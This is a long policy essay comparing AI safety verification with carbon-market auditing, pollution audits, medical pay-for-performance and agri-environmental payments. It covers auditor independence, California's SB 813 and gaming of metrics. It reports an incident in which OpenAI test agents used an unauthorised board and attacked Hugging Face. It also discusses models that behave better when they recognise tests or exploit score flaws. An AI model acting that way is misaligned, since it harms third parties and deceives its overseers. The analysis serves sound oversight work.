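Auditing in carbon markets still works much as it did in Gujarat before the trial. The project developer chooses and pays an auditor from a list approved by a registry such as Verra. In an editorial in *Science*, Cynthia Giles, who used to run enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor, argued that this kind of auditing cannot guarantee that credits are real (Giles and Coglianese, 2025).

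Giles and Coglianese's argument is partly financial. An auditor who rejected most of a project's credits, as the research on over-crediting suggests many should, would probably never work for a developer again. Their argument is also psychological. *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, a podcast from the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, describes experiments in which auditors who merely imagined working for the seller in a made-up transaction leaned towards the seller's view. In another experiment, researchers tried to reduce this bias by making auditors explain their reasoning to a panel, but it grew. Giles and Coglianese expect the bias to be strongest where the evidence leaves most to judgement, and a forest project's baseline is almost entirely judgement.

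They also looked at 95 Verra projects that the registry or other researchers had already found to be seriously over-credited. Of the 33 auditors on Verra's list, 21 had worked on at least one of them.

Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* objects that 95 known failures out of 2,485 registered projects are weak evidence about the rest, and that four auditors did most of the faulty validations. It points out that clients pay for audits in nearly every regulated industry ("Who else would?"), and argues that oversight matters more than who pays. Verra reviews every audit, introduced auditor scorecards in 2024, and has suspended four auditors over 37 rice-growing projects.

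In a reply that REDD-Monitor reprinted in *Caveat emptor*, Giles and Coglianese say they never claimed the 95 projects were typical. They wanted to know whether a few bad firms or many ordinary ones had approved the projects. They add that Verra is poorly placed to be strict with auditors, because its own fees rise with the number of credits.

Their count makes it hard to blame a couple of rogue firms, but it is weak evidence that the payment system caused the failures. An auditor who wrongly approves one project in 20, for whatever reason, has an 87% chance of wrongly approving at least one of 40 projects. To isolate the effect of payment, researchers would need a comparison group of auditors whom developers did not choose. The Gujarat study had one, and its results support the argument about carbon auditors much more strongly than the 95 projects do.

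Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) therefore recommends assigning carbon auditors independently, for instance at random from a qualified pool, and publishing failed audits. This should reduce bias in auditors' judgements, but it would do little about the worst fault in forest credits, which is inflated baselines. Verra describes the auditor's job as checking whether a project has followed the rules. Under the older rules, a developer could follow an approved method and still get a baseline several times too high, and even a perfectly independent auditor would have had to confirm that the developer had followed the method. Nobody could check the baseline by visiting the site either, because the forest loss it predicts never happened.

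### Who lets the AI verifier in

AI developers also mostly choose their own outside testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims rely entirely on the companies' own tests or on testers the companies select. That is slightly too strong, because government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models. But the developer usually decides which testers get more access than the public has.

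An inquiry in August 2026 shows how this works. In July, OpenAI had run a hacking experiment with tens of thousands of AI agents. About 1,200 of them began using an unauthorised message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff carried out the inquiry with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

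METR (2026) took no fee from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models. The investigators needed AI to get through the enormous volume of transcripts. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. The investigators themselves warned that this reliance could weaken the investigation, according to *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

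The credits would make little sense as a bribe, since METR spent them on the inquiry and its findings were unflattering to OpenAI. The choice of model is more worrying, because a model that shares the faults of the agents under investigation might overlook or excuse them. Similarly, if a Gujarat plant had lent the auditor its own pollution meter, a sensible regulator would have wanted a second one, even though the plant's meter might have worked perfectly.

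OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry would cover, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. Investigators can report truthfully on everything in those 18 days and still leave out something the public needs to know.

OpenAI was generous within those limits. It shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and Redwood Research calls the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. Still, testers who depend on a company's goodwill for their next investigation have some reason to stay on good terms with it, as do auditors who want to be hired again. Refusing all fees does not remove this dependence, though nothing suggests that the dependence softened METR's report.

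*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, treats access as central, arguing that auditors need deep, secure access to information that companies do not publish. It defines four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level examines particular systems for a limited time. At the highest level, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. These levels would help a buyer or an insurer, who may now see only that a company had "independent testing". They indicate how far to trust the auditor's findings, but not whether the auditor looked for the right dangers.

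### California's voluntary verifiers

On 9 September 2026 the governor of California signed SB 813, which sets up official recognition for AI verifiers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency still has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an "independent verification organization" and the procedures for suspending one. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise and are free of the assessed company's control.

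The law does not require any developer to hire a verifier. A developer that hires one can pay market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result.

That rule forbids tying the fee to the result, but Gujarat's auditors also had reason to be lenient if they wanted to be hired again. Suppose a developer pays a verifier $200,000 for each yearly assessment. The fee is the same whatever the result, so the contract is legal. But if the developer responds to a bad result by hiring someone else for the next four years, the verifier loses $800,000 in fees by being honest. The agency's conflict-of-interest rules could address this, for example by limiting how long a developer can keep the same verifier. Gujarat already had a similar limit before the trial, but it didn't stop the false reports.

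Developers may also be able to choose a verifier with an easier test. Each verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies, and safety tests with the same name often rank models differently. SB 813 requires verifiers to report every year on their methods, governance and funding, but not on the results of their assessments, so a developer that did badly with one verifier could quietly try another. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive.

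How much this distorts the results will depend on what a certificate is worth. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes an earlier version of the bill under which, if someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant could show otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This change makes certification less attractive, but also gives developers less reason to look for a lenient verifier. It partly addresses the warning in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

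The law sets no penalty for a bad assessment. In Gujarat, the plants that cleaned up were the ones that could expect the board to shut them down. California's verifiers will have to rely on buyers, insurers and courts to give developers a comparable reason to act.

### A clearing house for evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists has made the proposal closest to the Gujarat reform. It wants Congress to create a federal clearing house that would accredit AI auditors, help fund them and decide which auditor examines which company. The money would come from fees paid by AI companies that choose to take part.

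| Arrangement | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the trial | The plant | The plant, at a negotiated price |
| Gujarat during the trial | A random draw | A central pool, at a rate set in advance |
| Gujarat since 2015 | A random draw | The plant, at a fixed fee |
| Verra's carbon credits | The project developer | The project developer, at a negotiated price |
| California's SB 813 | The AI developer | The AI developer, at a market rate that cannot depend on the result |
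| The proposed clearing house | The clearing house | AI companies that opt in, through fees |

Companies would still provide the money but, as in Gujarat since 2015, they couldn't reward a lenient auditor with more work. However, the auditors would share an interest in keeping companies in the scheme, because they would all lose fees if strict audits drove members away.

The weak point is that joining is voluntary. A developer that expects a bad result can stay out, so those that join will probably be safer than average. This would reverse the adverse selection in carbon markets, where the worst projects had the most reason to enter. It would be harmless only if buyers treated a missing audit as a bad sign. Making audits compulsory may not be enough to solve the problem. Gujarat could close a plant for failing to submit an audit, yet about 30% of the plants in the trial did not submit one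 in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that the dirtiest were among them.

A clearing house would also need something like the colleges' rechecks, because random assignment removes an auditor's reason to please the client without giving the auditor a reason to work hard. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests, which would cost much less than repeating every audit.

### What an honest verifier can't repair

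Rechecks would work well for many claims about AI safety scores. A second team can establish whether a developer tested the model it released and whether it reported the score correctly. A verifier not chosen by the developer could also insist on seeing every version the developer had tried. That would prevent the developer from publishing only the best of 27 attempts, as Chatbot Arena's rules allowed.

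Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses 98% of dangerous requests in a standard test. An independent verifier finds that the true score is 90%, and a second team gets the same result. A reform like Gujarat's would then have exposed eight points of false reporting. But if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, and refuses only 70% of such requests in real use, both teams' scores still overstate that rate by 20 points. Because both teams ran the same test, their agreement is not evidence that the test predicts how the model behaves in real use.

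In Gujarat the colleges measured the pollution itself, as it left the plant. An AI verifier usually measures a proxy, and making the verifier independent does not improve the proxy. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that outside assessment could miss the most important sources of risk, or the harms that affect people most. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much. Paying those auditors from a central pool would not have widened the scope of the audits.

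Plants in Gujarat had a form of evaluation awareness, because they knew in advance when the auditor was coming and could switch on their pollution controls for the day. The colleges came unannounced. An AI model is harder to surprise, because it may recognise a test from the content, whenever the test takes place. Checking records of the model's real use would come closer to an unannounced visit, but a verifier needs far more access for that than for running a benchmark.

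The accuracy bonus would be the riskiest part of the package to copy. In Gujarat, an auditor whose reading differed greatly from the recheck was probably wrong. If AI verifiers were paid more for agreeing with a second team, they would earn the most by running familiar tests in the usual way. A red-teamer who found a dangerous flaw that the second team had missed would lose the bonus.

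## Is AI testing enough like ecosystem payments for the comparison to predict anything?

The comparison can predict what kinds of distortion to expect when someone pays for an AI safety score, but not how large they will be. AI developers, like the developers of forest carbon projects, want credit for preventing harm. Nobody can directly count harm that didn't happen, so both can overstate how much they prevented. But safety has no unit as well defined as a ton of carbon, and an AI model can react to a test in ways that a forest can't.

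| Feature | Forest carbon credits | AI safety scores |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Companies and governments with emissions to offset | Insurers, corporate customers, funders, regulators |
| Seller | Project developer | AI developer |
| Unit | One metric ton of carbon dioxide | None: each test has its own scale |
| Baseline | Forest loss without the project | Risk without the model, or safety without the payment |
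| Where harm can move | Forest outside the project | Other models, and uses nobody tests |
| How long the result should last | Decades | Until the next update or new tool |
| What a good result allows | Emitting a ton | Releasing a model or training it further |

### Buyers who lose and buyers who don't

A company that buys a worthless carbon credit may lose very little. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025) reports that companies use credits to label coffee, bottled water and jet fuel carbon neutral. The label looks the same whether or not the credit is real. An insurer that trusts a worthless safety score has more reason to check, because it has to pay claims. A corporate customer that only wants a certificate for its files has less reason to check, much like the company selling coffee.

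In both markets the seller usually knows more than the buyer. A forest owner knows whether anyone planned to log, and an AI developer knows what it trained the model on and how many versions it tried. But the AI developer may not know how dangerous its own model is. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. A safety score can therefore be badly wrong even if nobody has hidden anything.

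### Which baseline?

AI developers often report marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline. The baseline might be what people can do without AI, the models available in 2023, the developer's previous model or a competitor's model. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would do so only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that its safeguards would stay more protective than the competitor's.

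The choice of baseline can matter as much in AI testing as it does for forests. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, warn that each new model may look safe compared with existing ones while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success without AI, and each of five successive models adds two percentage points. A developer that accepts an increase of up to three points over the latest model would release all five, raising the chance of success to 11%. If the developer applied the same limit to the increase over a world without AI, the second model would already exceed it.

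AI researchers have one advantage in that they can use randomised trials to measure how much a model adds to the risk. But such a trial doesn't measure what an insurer's discount achieved.

A baseline that changes over time has different effects in the two cases. Swinfield and colleagues want forest projects compared with similar unprotected forest over the same period, because this shows what each project caused. AI developers use a competitor's model as the baseline for deciding how much risk is acceptable. If one developer weakens its safeguards and the others follow, the baseline gets worse, and each can say that it added almost no risk.

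### Harm that moves and gains that expire

A fraudster refused by one model can try another. If a certified model refuses 100 fraudsters and 60 get the same help elsewhere, only 40 of the refusals prevented anything. Forest projects have the same problem, called leakage, when protecting one area moves the clearing to other land.

Leakage is a reason to issue fewer credits in carbon markets, but in AI it has become an argument for weaker safeguards, on the grounds that strict ones achieve little if a competitor's are weak. Williams and colleagues find this intuitively reasonable but say it holds only under certain conditions. Accidents, such as harmful health advice, are likely to increase with the number of people using a model, whatever competitors do. Two models with different abilities may also do more harm together than either could alone. And a developer can't easily confirm that a competitor's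 safeguards are weaker, because some safeguards can't be seen from outside.

Carbon and habitat schemes also specify how long a gain must last. California requires forest carbon to stay stored for 100 years, while England requires new habitat to last at least 30. *Permanence Risks to Biodiversity and Nature-Based Carbon Offsets* (Dhond, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 137 studies of what can cut such gains short. Institutional weaknesses, such as poor monitoring and enforcement, appeared in 77% of the studies, and physical dangers, such as fire, in 34%.

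A safety score can become outdated much sooner than an ecosystem measurement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that an AI system's abilities and risks increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. A customer who connects a certified model to new tools may therefore make its score outdated without changing the model.

### A good result as permission

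Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country could use carbon credits to cut its own emissions by less. In an example from Romm and colleagues, Germany has to cut 100 million tons, but it pays for a renewable energy plant in Cambodia that should save 10 million, so it has to cut only 90 million itself. If Cambodia would have built the plant anyway, the world emits 10 million tons more than the treaty was meant to allow.

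A good test result can work similarly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies on how they test for severe risks and which safeguards follow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes thresholds that determine whether, with safeguards in place, a developer can release a model with dangerous abilities or train it further. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that emerging safety practices for the most advanced AI often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it.

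A false safety result, like a bad carbon credit, does harm only if it changes what someone does. But a bad credit allows at most one extra ton of emissions, while one false pass could lead to a dangerous model being released to millions of people.

### Compute instead of carbon

Carbon dioxide can be measured in tons, but safety has no comparable physical unit. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, World Economic Forum, February 2026) proposes regulating computing power (compute), which companies already meter and bill. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs and issue permits that developers could trade. Independent evaluations would set a risk multiplier for each developer, so those with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the cap, and permit auctions would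 fund evaluation in countries that lack it.

The European Union's emissions trading scheme is a better model for this than forest credits. A power station in that scheme needs permits for what it emits, so nobody has to estimate what it would have emitted otherwise. Christoph reports that emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by about 47%, although some of that fall would probably have happened without it.

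The multiplier brings back the old problem because it rewards a safety score. Suppose a training run uses 1,000 units of compute and a permit for one unit costs $50,000. A developer with a multiplier of 0.8 needs 800 permits, and one with 1.2 needs 1,200, so the better score saves $20 million. Inflated scores would also loosen the cap. If every developer got its multiplier down to 0.8, 10,000 permits would cover 12,500 units of compute, whether or not any developer had become safer.

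Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm" and that permits could be only one layer of regulation. Developers might split their training runs to stay below the threshold, and monitoring could turn into government surveillance of private companies. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends a more modest use of compute, as a sign that a model may be risky and needs a closer look. Compute doesn't have to be nearly as good a measure for that purpose as it does for a market.

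### What a forest can't do

An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a forest cannot do. A safety score can therefore be misleading even when the developer and the tester are both honest. In carbon markets, someone has to distort the result, by choosing a flattering baseline or making extra waste gas.

A developer can also train a model directly on the score. Training automatically adjusts the model towards whatever earns a higher score, including in ways nobody at the company had thought of. This can be useful if the score is a good guide to safety. But if the score has a flaw, the model is likely to end up exploiting it much sooner than a landholder would exploit one in a payment scheme, because the landholder has to decide whether the payment is worth responding to and then wait for trees to grow.

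The most important difference is that one AI disaster can outweigh the benefits of many safe models, whereas a forest project that saves nothing doesn't cancel what the others save. If nine forest projects each save 1,000 tons of carbon dioxide and a tenth saves nothing, the total is still 9,000 tons. A buyer who expects only one credit in six to be real can buy six times as many. Buying more safety scores doesn't make up for their unreliability in the same way. If 99 certified models each prevent $1 million of harm and the hundredth causes a $1 billion disaster, the total is a loss of $901 million.

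A measure that is accurate enough on average for a carbon buyer can therefore be useless to someone worried about catastrophe. The difference matters less for ordinary harms, such as invented refund policies or leaked customer records, because these add up across models much as tons of carbon do across forests.

### Doctors and the care nobody paid for

The best figures on neglect of unrewarded work come from medicine. In 2004 the UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework made up to a quarter of family doctors' income depend on targets, such as the share of patients with diabetes whose blood pressure they had recorded. *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) followed 23 rewarded and 19 unrewarded activities in 148 practices. It projected the trends from the three years to early 2003 and compared the projections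 with what the doctors did.

| Type of care | First year, against trend | Third year, against trend |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement, rewarded | +14.5 points | +3.9 points |
| Measurement, unrewarded | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Prescribing, rewarded | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Prescribing, unrewarded | −0.9 | −1.7 |

Most unrewarded care did not get worse in absolute terms. For example, the share of patients with high blood pressure who had received a particular kidney test rose from 33% to 90% over six years, but it would have reached 96% if the earlier trend had continued. The scheme began everywhere at once, so there were no practices outside it to use as a comparison. Progress might have slowed anyway as rates approached 100%.

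*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. Rewarded care was typically 6.1 points above trend after one year but only 0.7 after three. When payments for some activities stopped, recorded quality fell, and after three years it was typically 12.8 points below what the researchers would have expected. Part of that fall was probably due to doctors recording less of what they did. Ho and colleagues also report a typical shortfall of 1.9 points in unrewarded care, but this comes from the same 19 activities, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier result.

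The review also has evidence of drift. Blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were lower than readings from other times of year, and tended to match the payment target. Measures closer to patients' health gave mixed results. Hospital admissions for the conditions covered fell compared with other admissions, but deaths from those conditions did not fall faster than expected. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* found no association between the size of a payment and how much the care was likely to improve health.

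### Teachers who changed the answers

When failing had serious consequences in Chicago's schools, some staff cheated. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for classrooms with unusual blocks of identical answers and large gains in test scores that vanished the next year. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in 4% to 5% of classrooms each year, or about 200 classrooms according to their working paper, Jacob and Levitt (2002). Their method missed most moderate cheating, so the true figure was probably higher.

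In 1996 the city began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading. It soon also began holding back pupils who did badly. On the strictest measure, suspected cheating affected 1.1% of classroom tests. In classrooms one standard deviation below average, the probation rule raised this rate by 0.43 percentage points and the rule on holding pupils back raised it by about 0.65. Classrooms one standard deviation above average showed no significant change.

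The city let the researchers check their suspicions by retesting more than 100 classrooms in 2002 under conditions that prevented cheating. The classes they most suspected had gained 28.8 points in reading over the previous year, twice the city average of 14.3. On the retest, their gain fell to 12.6 points. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns had gained 20.6 points, and the retest showed no drop.

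Much of the rise in Chicago's scores did not come from cheating. The Chicago Reporter said cheating explained no more than 10% of the gains, though it was describing an early version of the study that estimated less cheating than the later one.

### What ecosystem payments add

The doctors' scheme is better evidence than any forest payment program of whether paying for one task leads people to neglect another, because researchers tracked both rewarded and unrewarded tasks in the same practices before and after payments began. The Chicago retests are also better evidence than forest programs of how people manipulate a test.

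In carbon markets, unlike in most of these cases, sellers help to set their own baselines and buyers use the result as permission to do harm. Carbon markets also show how harm can move to places that nobody checks. An AI developer that compares its model with a competitor's, reports a small marginal risk and then releases the model is more like a forest project selling carbon credits than a family doctor.

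The size of the error in any of these fields doesn't predict its size in AI safety scores. Forest projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evidence supported, but a refusal rate can't exceed 100%. If a model actually refuses 80% of dangerous requests, its score can overstate that rate by at most a quarter. The error in its failure rate could be much larger, because a reported rate of 1% would understate the true 20% by a factor of 20.

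### Predictions that could turn out wrong

A useful prediction must specify the contract, the distortion and how to observe it. Suppose an insurer offers a discount to any developer whose model scores at least 95% on a published refusal test. The school evidence suggests that scores will become less reliable, mainly among developers whose models would otherwise fall short. An independent tester could check this by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If those developers' models averaged 91% on the published test and 90% on new questions before the discount, and 97% and 92% afterwards, the gap would have grown from one point to five. The published scores would have drifted from the models' actual performance, but without harm, because the models would also have become two points better at refusing. If the gap stayed at one point, the prediction would be wrong. If a model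 recognises both tests and behaves differently outside them, only records of real use would show it.

The forest record supports a different prediction: when contracts let the developer choose the baseline for marginal risk, errors should favour the developer. To test this, outside researchers could recalculate each published result against one fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, using a method chosen in advance. If errors were equally likely in either direction, about half of the corrections should make the model look safer. If 17 out of 20 made it look more dangerous, chance would be a poor explanation, since 17 or more would occur by chance less than once in 700 tries.

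The doctors' scheme suggests that if a certificate comes to determine a large part of a developer's income, safety work the certificate doesn't cover will fall behind its earlier trend within about three years, even if that work continues to improve. Doran and colleagues could detect this effect among doctors only because they had patient records from before the scheme began. To detect it in AI, someone would have to choose a set of unrewarded tests and start running them before the certificate became valuable.

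## How can a buyer pay for safety and not only for the score?

A buyer can pay less for each point, pay partly for work that is hard to fake, hide the test, hold back some of the money, or let experts decide who earned payment. Evidence from farms supports mixing payment for work with payment for results, while the case for hidden tests is mostly theoretical. None of these methods gives a developer enough reason to prevent a disaster whose damage it could not afford to pay for.

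### Smaller rewards and more steps

The simplest remedy is to pay less per point, since smaller payments cause smaller distortions, which do little harm. But smaller payments also achieve less. Wuepper and Huber (2022), in *Comparing effectiveness and return on investment of action- and results-based agri-environmental payments*, studied Swiss payments for farmland wildlife. When the government raised payments by 1%, farmers enrolled about 0.6% more land under payments for farming practices and about 1% more under payments for rare plants. A buyer who halved a payment to avoid distortion could also lose much of its benefit.

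The size of the steps in payment also matters. If an insurer gives a discount at 95% and nothing at 94%, a developer at 94% has a strong reason to gain one point, but a developer at 60% or 99% has little reason to improve. Swiss farmers face a similar step. They earn the results payment for grassland only if it has at least six plant species from an official list. *The effect of result‐based agri‐environmental payments on biodiversity* (Schaub, Roth and Bonev, 2025) used plant surveys covering 20 years to study the government's 2014 increase in this payment. Biodiversity increased on plots that had almost qualified, but not on plots that already qualified. Plots far below the threshold also responded less, according to Agrarforschung Schweiz's *Result-based Agri-environmental Payments*.

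A buyer can set several score thresholds and pay more at each one. In Lower Saxony, Germany, a pilot scheme kept the old threshold for plant species and added higher ones with higher payments. Schaub, Pfaff and Bonev analysed 6.7 million bird records from volunteers in *Biodiversity and the design of result-based payments* (2025) and found that the extra thresholds increased bird diversity. Nobody paid the farmers for birds, so improving the payments for plants had also helped an unpaid goal. An insurer could likewise offer larger discounts as safety scores reach 80%, 90%, 95% and 98%. But if developers can raise their scores by rehearsing for the test, extra thresholds give more of them a reason to rehearse.

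### Paying for work, results or both

In *Should We Pay for Ecosystem Service Outputs, Inputs or Both?*, White and Hanley (2016) model a regulator who wants farmers to look after native vegetation. The regulator can pay for inputs (land and effort), output (the condition of the vegetation), or both. If the regulator knows every farmer's costs, paying for inputs and paying for output give the same result at the same price.

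Farmers know their costs better than the regulator does. If one farmer can set land aside cheaply and another can't, the first can pretend to have high costs and keep the difference. The regulator can make this less profitable by asking farmers who report high costs for less land and relatively more labour, because the two farmers differ only in what land costs them. But that works only if the contract specifies inputs, since a farmer paid for output chooses the cheapest mixture of land and labour. White and Hanley therefore find that input contracts cost the regulator less, though only slightly less in their simulation of farms in Western Australia.

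The regulator there can easily check whether a farmer has fenced off an area, but can hardly check the weeding, replanting and control of grazing. White and Hanley show that a contract on land and output can do as well as one on land and effort, because the two things the regulator can see reveal the third. Suppose that

condition score = √(hectares × days of work)

A farmer who fences 10 hectares and reaches a score of 20 must have worked 40 days, so the regulator doesn't need to monitor the work. White and Hanley advise regulators to base contracts on such "costly-to-fake" variables, and find this more cost-effective than monitoring effort and fining farmers who do too little.

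This reasoning fails if something else affects the score. If a drought lowered it to 15, the regulator would infer only 22.5 days of work. The model also assumes that the regulator measures what it wants. If farmers could raise the score without helping the vegetation, the regulator would mistake this for real work. The model therefore shows how to buy a well-measured good cheaply, but it doesn't solve the multitask problem.

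Switzerland has a mixed scheme of this kind. Farmers receive one payment for managing grassland gently, for example by mowing late and using no fertiliser, and a second payment for the same land if it has enough of the listed plants. The 2014 reform raised the first payment for some farmers, the second for others, and both for many. Wuepper and Huber used the 14% of farmers who got neither increase as a comparison group.

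| Payment that rose | Extra land per farm | Extra income from land already enrolled | Estimated benefit per extra franc spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| For practices | 0.48 hectares | 819 francs | 1.0 |
| For results | 0.40 hectares | 400 francs | 3.6 |
| Both: practices | 0.58 hectares | 708 francs | 1.1 |
| Both: results | 0.62 hectares | 464 francs | 3.2 |

The third column shows money that made no difference because it paid for land farmers had already enrolled. The results payment wasted less money this way. Its higher benefit also depends on how Wuepper and Huber valued the land. Using surveys of what people would pay for different kinds of grassland, they valued a hectare rich in plant species at 5,580 francs and an ordinary enrolled hectare at 2,342. Even without those values, the results payment cost less, at about 1,500 francs of extra spending per extra hectare, compared with 2,300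 for the practice payment.

Raising both payments together worked about as well as raising either alone, within the margins of error. But Wuepper and Huber measured the area that qualified for payment and did not count wildlife.

Chaplin, Mills and Chiswell (2021), in *Developing payment-by-results approaches for agri-environment schemes*, tested payment for results alone on 15 farms in eastern England. Farmers sowed plots to feed birds in winter and received nothing if no seed crop established itself, £168 a hectare if one did, and up to £842 a hectare for five or more. Their plots averaged 4.9 crops, compared with 2.9 on the same farmers' plots under an older practice-based scheme and 2.7 on plots elsewhere.

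Some of this difference probably came from the rules, since the older scheme required only three crops. The farmers had also volunteered and received a lot of training. But about half of the comparison plots had two crops or fewer, so paying for sowing had often produced poor results.

The trial had its own problems. The farmers concentrated on seed crops, which gave the plots a less suitable structure, and they used more fertiliser and weedkiller while establishing the plots. They also disliked the risk of going unpaid, and by the second year 75% of them opposed giving farmers nothing for a failed plot, although their own plots had done well.

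A mixed scheme can reduce that risk by guaranteeing part of the payment. *Making results-based payments work across Europe* describes schemes in Ireland, England and Flanders that combine results payments with a base payment or support for particular actions. Teagasc's *Reflections and Synthesis* (2025) counts Ireland's Burren Programme, which used a mixture for many years, as a success. Its farmers' average habitat score rose from about 6.8 in 2010 to 7.8 in 2022, according to a former programme manager quoted by Agriland. Because the farmers were paid for that score, the rise is weaker evidence than the German bird records.

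A payer can also keep bad weather from affecting a farmer's payment by paying for the results that an ecological model predicts from the farmer's actions. In the simulations of *Improving the ecological and economic performance* (2023), this gave better predicted results than paying for actions on the same budget, and left farmers better off. Its success would depend on the model's accuracy.

### Security work, staff time and access

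A large AI customer could also pay a developer a fixed sum to protect its models from theft, employ a team to look for unknown faults, and give outside testers access to records of real use. It could add a smaller sum for good results on an independent test. The developer would have less reason to rehearse for the test, because most of the money would not depend on it.

Access is the hardest of these to fake, because testers can tell whether they have the records they need. Access doesn't make a model safer by itself, but it makes the other checks more reliable. Outsiders can also check much of the security work. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that cyber insurers used to rely on long yearly questionnaires but now scan their customers' systems continuously. The insurers have also agreed on some precautions that every customer must take.

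Staff time is easier to fake. A payroll shows how many safety researchers a company employs, but the company could give that title to engineers who mostly do other work. It might also have employed the researchers anyway, in which case the buyer's money changes nothing, as happened with much of the extra Swiss money. And a developer paid by the hour has no financial reason to find a faster way to do the work.

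### Tests that developers can't see

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats AI testing as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants the model to do well on every task that matters to society, while the developer wants a high score. The evaluator knows only some of these tasks, and the developer may know others, perhaps from its own private safety tests.

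If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer does best by training for those and ignoring the rest. Truong and colleagues prove that no way of scoring a fixed public set can guarantee the best model if the set leaves out something that matters. Their proof adds a very important task on which the top-scoring model does badly. This is a worst case, so a public test can still work well if the skills it rewards also help with what it leaves out.

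Their remedy is to keep the tasks secret and score the model on one drawn at random. The developer then does best by training for everything it thinks the evaluator might test, in proportion to how likely each task seems. That may include dangers the evaluator has never heard of, because the developer doesn't know what the evaluator has missed. The loss, compared with the best possible model, is limited:

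loss ≤ 4B × distance between the developer's belief and what matters

B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. The distance is the share of the weight that would have to move for the developer's beliefs about what will be tested to match how much each task matters. Suppose cyberattacks and biological weapons matter equally, but the developer expects a question on cyberattacks 60% of the time. The distance is then 0.1, so the loss is at most 0.4B, or 40 points on a 100-point scale. The loss can never exceed B, so the guarantee adds no information once the distance reaches 0.25.

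The remedy also depends on the developer believing that the evaluator tests more than it does. If everyone knows that the evaluator tests only in English, drawing English questions at random gives the developer no reason to make the model safe in Hindi.

A score based on one task is also very noisy. If a model's scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 10 tasks is typically off by about 6 points, and an average over 100 tasks by about 2. But each task that the evaluator reveals teaches the developer more about the test. If the evaluator reveals *k* tasks in each of *t* rounds, and there are N tasks altogether, then

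loss ≤ 4B × *kt* / (*kt* + N)

With 1,000 tasks and 10 revealed per round, the limit is about 0.04B after the first round and 0.36B after the tenth. After 34 rounds it is (4 × 340 / 1,340)B, or about 1.01B, so it no longer guarantees anything. If the evaluator reveals 100 tasks per round to get a steadier score, the limit stops guaranteeing anything after four rounds.

The theory can no longer rule out that the developer has beaten the test by then, though it may not have. The 4 in the formula is also cautious, because the same assumptions support a 2, which would make the guarantee last for 100 rounds of 10 tasks. But the formula assumes that the developer starts with an accurate belief about what matters, and gives that belief as much weight as 1,000 observed tasks. A developer less sure of its belief would learn faster from each round, and the guarantee would end sooner.

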